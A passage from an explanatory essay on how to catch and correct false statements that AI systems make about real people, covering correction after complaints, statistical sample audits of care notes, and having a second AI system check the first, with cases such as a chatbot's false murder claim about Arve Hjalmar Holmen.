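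By then ChatGPT had started to search the web, and its answers no longer included the story. But a correct answer to a new question does not mean that the model itself has been corrected. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that in an earlier noyb case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

noyb had tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office had no real say over the model. It even complained of "protection by inaction" from the Irish regulator. By June 2025 that regulator was leading the case. noyb's own record lists it as still pending a year and eight months after filing.

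Regulators are also getting more to read. Mehammer (2026) reports in *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet* that nearly half of the complaints Norway's data protection authority received in December 2025 were written wholly or partly by AI. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) describes a similar surge in Ireland, where commissioners have asked people to keep complaints short. AI makes it much easier for someone like Helen to write a complaint, but officials still have to read it, and she will wait longer if everyone sends ten pages.

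Correction after notice is therefore worthwhile for errors that cause harm slowly and that the subject is likely to see, but it does very little about a claim that one neighbour reads and never mentions to the subject.

### Auditing a sample

An audit doesn't depend on Helen noticing anything. Auditors take a random selection of care notes, compare them with the recordings, and estimate how often the software goes wrong. If they check n notes and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

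3 ÷ n

Reviewers would have to check 1,500 notes and find no serious falsehoods to be 95% confident that fewer than one note in 500 contains one. At $5 a note, this costs $7,500, compared with $250,000 for checking all 50,000 of the large county's notes.

If the rate is one in 500, the auditors should find about three false notes among the 1,500. They can correct those three, but another 97 or so will stay in people's files. The audit is far more useful if the errors share a cause that the supplier then fixes, such as the software mishearing the same word in all three notes.

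Audits are also the only one of these measures that can reliably find the bias Rickman measured, because auditors can repeat his gender-swapping test on the software a council uses.

What an audit finds depends on what the auditors check. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, spot-checked their work during 2025 as language models became common. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* explains that staff mainly checked whether the sources cited in an article existed. This check is quick and catches a typical error of language models. But an article could pass it after citing a genuine report about a crime and attaching it to the wrong Ashley MacIsaac. Auditing claims about people takes longer because auditors have to check whether the source supports the sentence and is about the same person.

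An audit can replace prior review when a single error does little harm and the main concern is a pattern of errors, as with most image captions. Accusations still need prior review, because a low average error rate doesn't help someone who is falsely accused.

### Having a second AI system check the first

A second model could compare every note with its recording, including the 48,500 notes that the auditors never open. Its accuracy wouldn't decline from boredom, as a caseworker's might after the first thousand notes.

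How well a second system can check the first depends mainly on what the second can consult. A model that checks a birthday from memory probably has no better information than the model that guessed it. A model that can look up documents has an advantage. In one encouraging example, ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story about Holmen, a change noyb attributes to the chatbot's access to the web.

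By contrast, a second system might not have caught the error in Kayser-Bril's case from the same year. Muck Rack, a service that automatically compiles journalists' work, collected the fake ArchZine articles from Google News. ChatGPT then told people who asked about him that he worked for the Bulgarian content farm. A second system that checked this claim online would have found ArchZine, his Muck Rack profile and a news listing, and might have counted them as three sources, although all three traced back to the same fake articles. A colleague of his would have known the claim was false without looking anything up.

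These two people's experiences show how automated checks can succeed or fail, but not how often. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system produces 10,000 statements about named people, 20 of them false. A second system that catches 90% of the false statements and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones would flag 18 false statements and about 100 true ones. If the company deletes everything flagged, it loses those 100 true statements and lets two false ones through, compared with ten if human reviewers read all 10,000 and caught half. If a person reviews the roughly 118 flagged statements instead, they can save many of the true ones, for about 1% of the work of reading everything.

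Now suppose that ten of the 20 falsehoods come from web pages that both systems treat as reliable. The second system misses all ten and one other, so 11 get through, and it no longer does better than the human reviewers. A company that wants to rely on automated checks should therefore test them on errors that have already spread to other websites, as well as on errors with no source.

For care notes, the recording isn't contaminated in this way, and a good second system might well catch more invented statements than a tired caseworker. If trials confirmed that, premise 4 would be false for errors that can be checked against the recording, and the argument from error would no longer justify having a person check for them. Human checks would still be worthwhile for what the microphone missed, such as Helen's empty fridge.

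The argument from answerability requires a person, so a second system doesn't satisfy it, but that person can often step in after a complaint. Holmen wrote to OpenAI about its chatbot's false story that he had killed his children, and he received a template reply. Paying someone to read and answer his letter would have cost very little, even for a company that could never afford to have people read every answer its chatbot gives.
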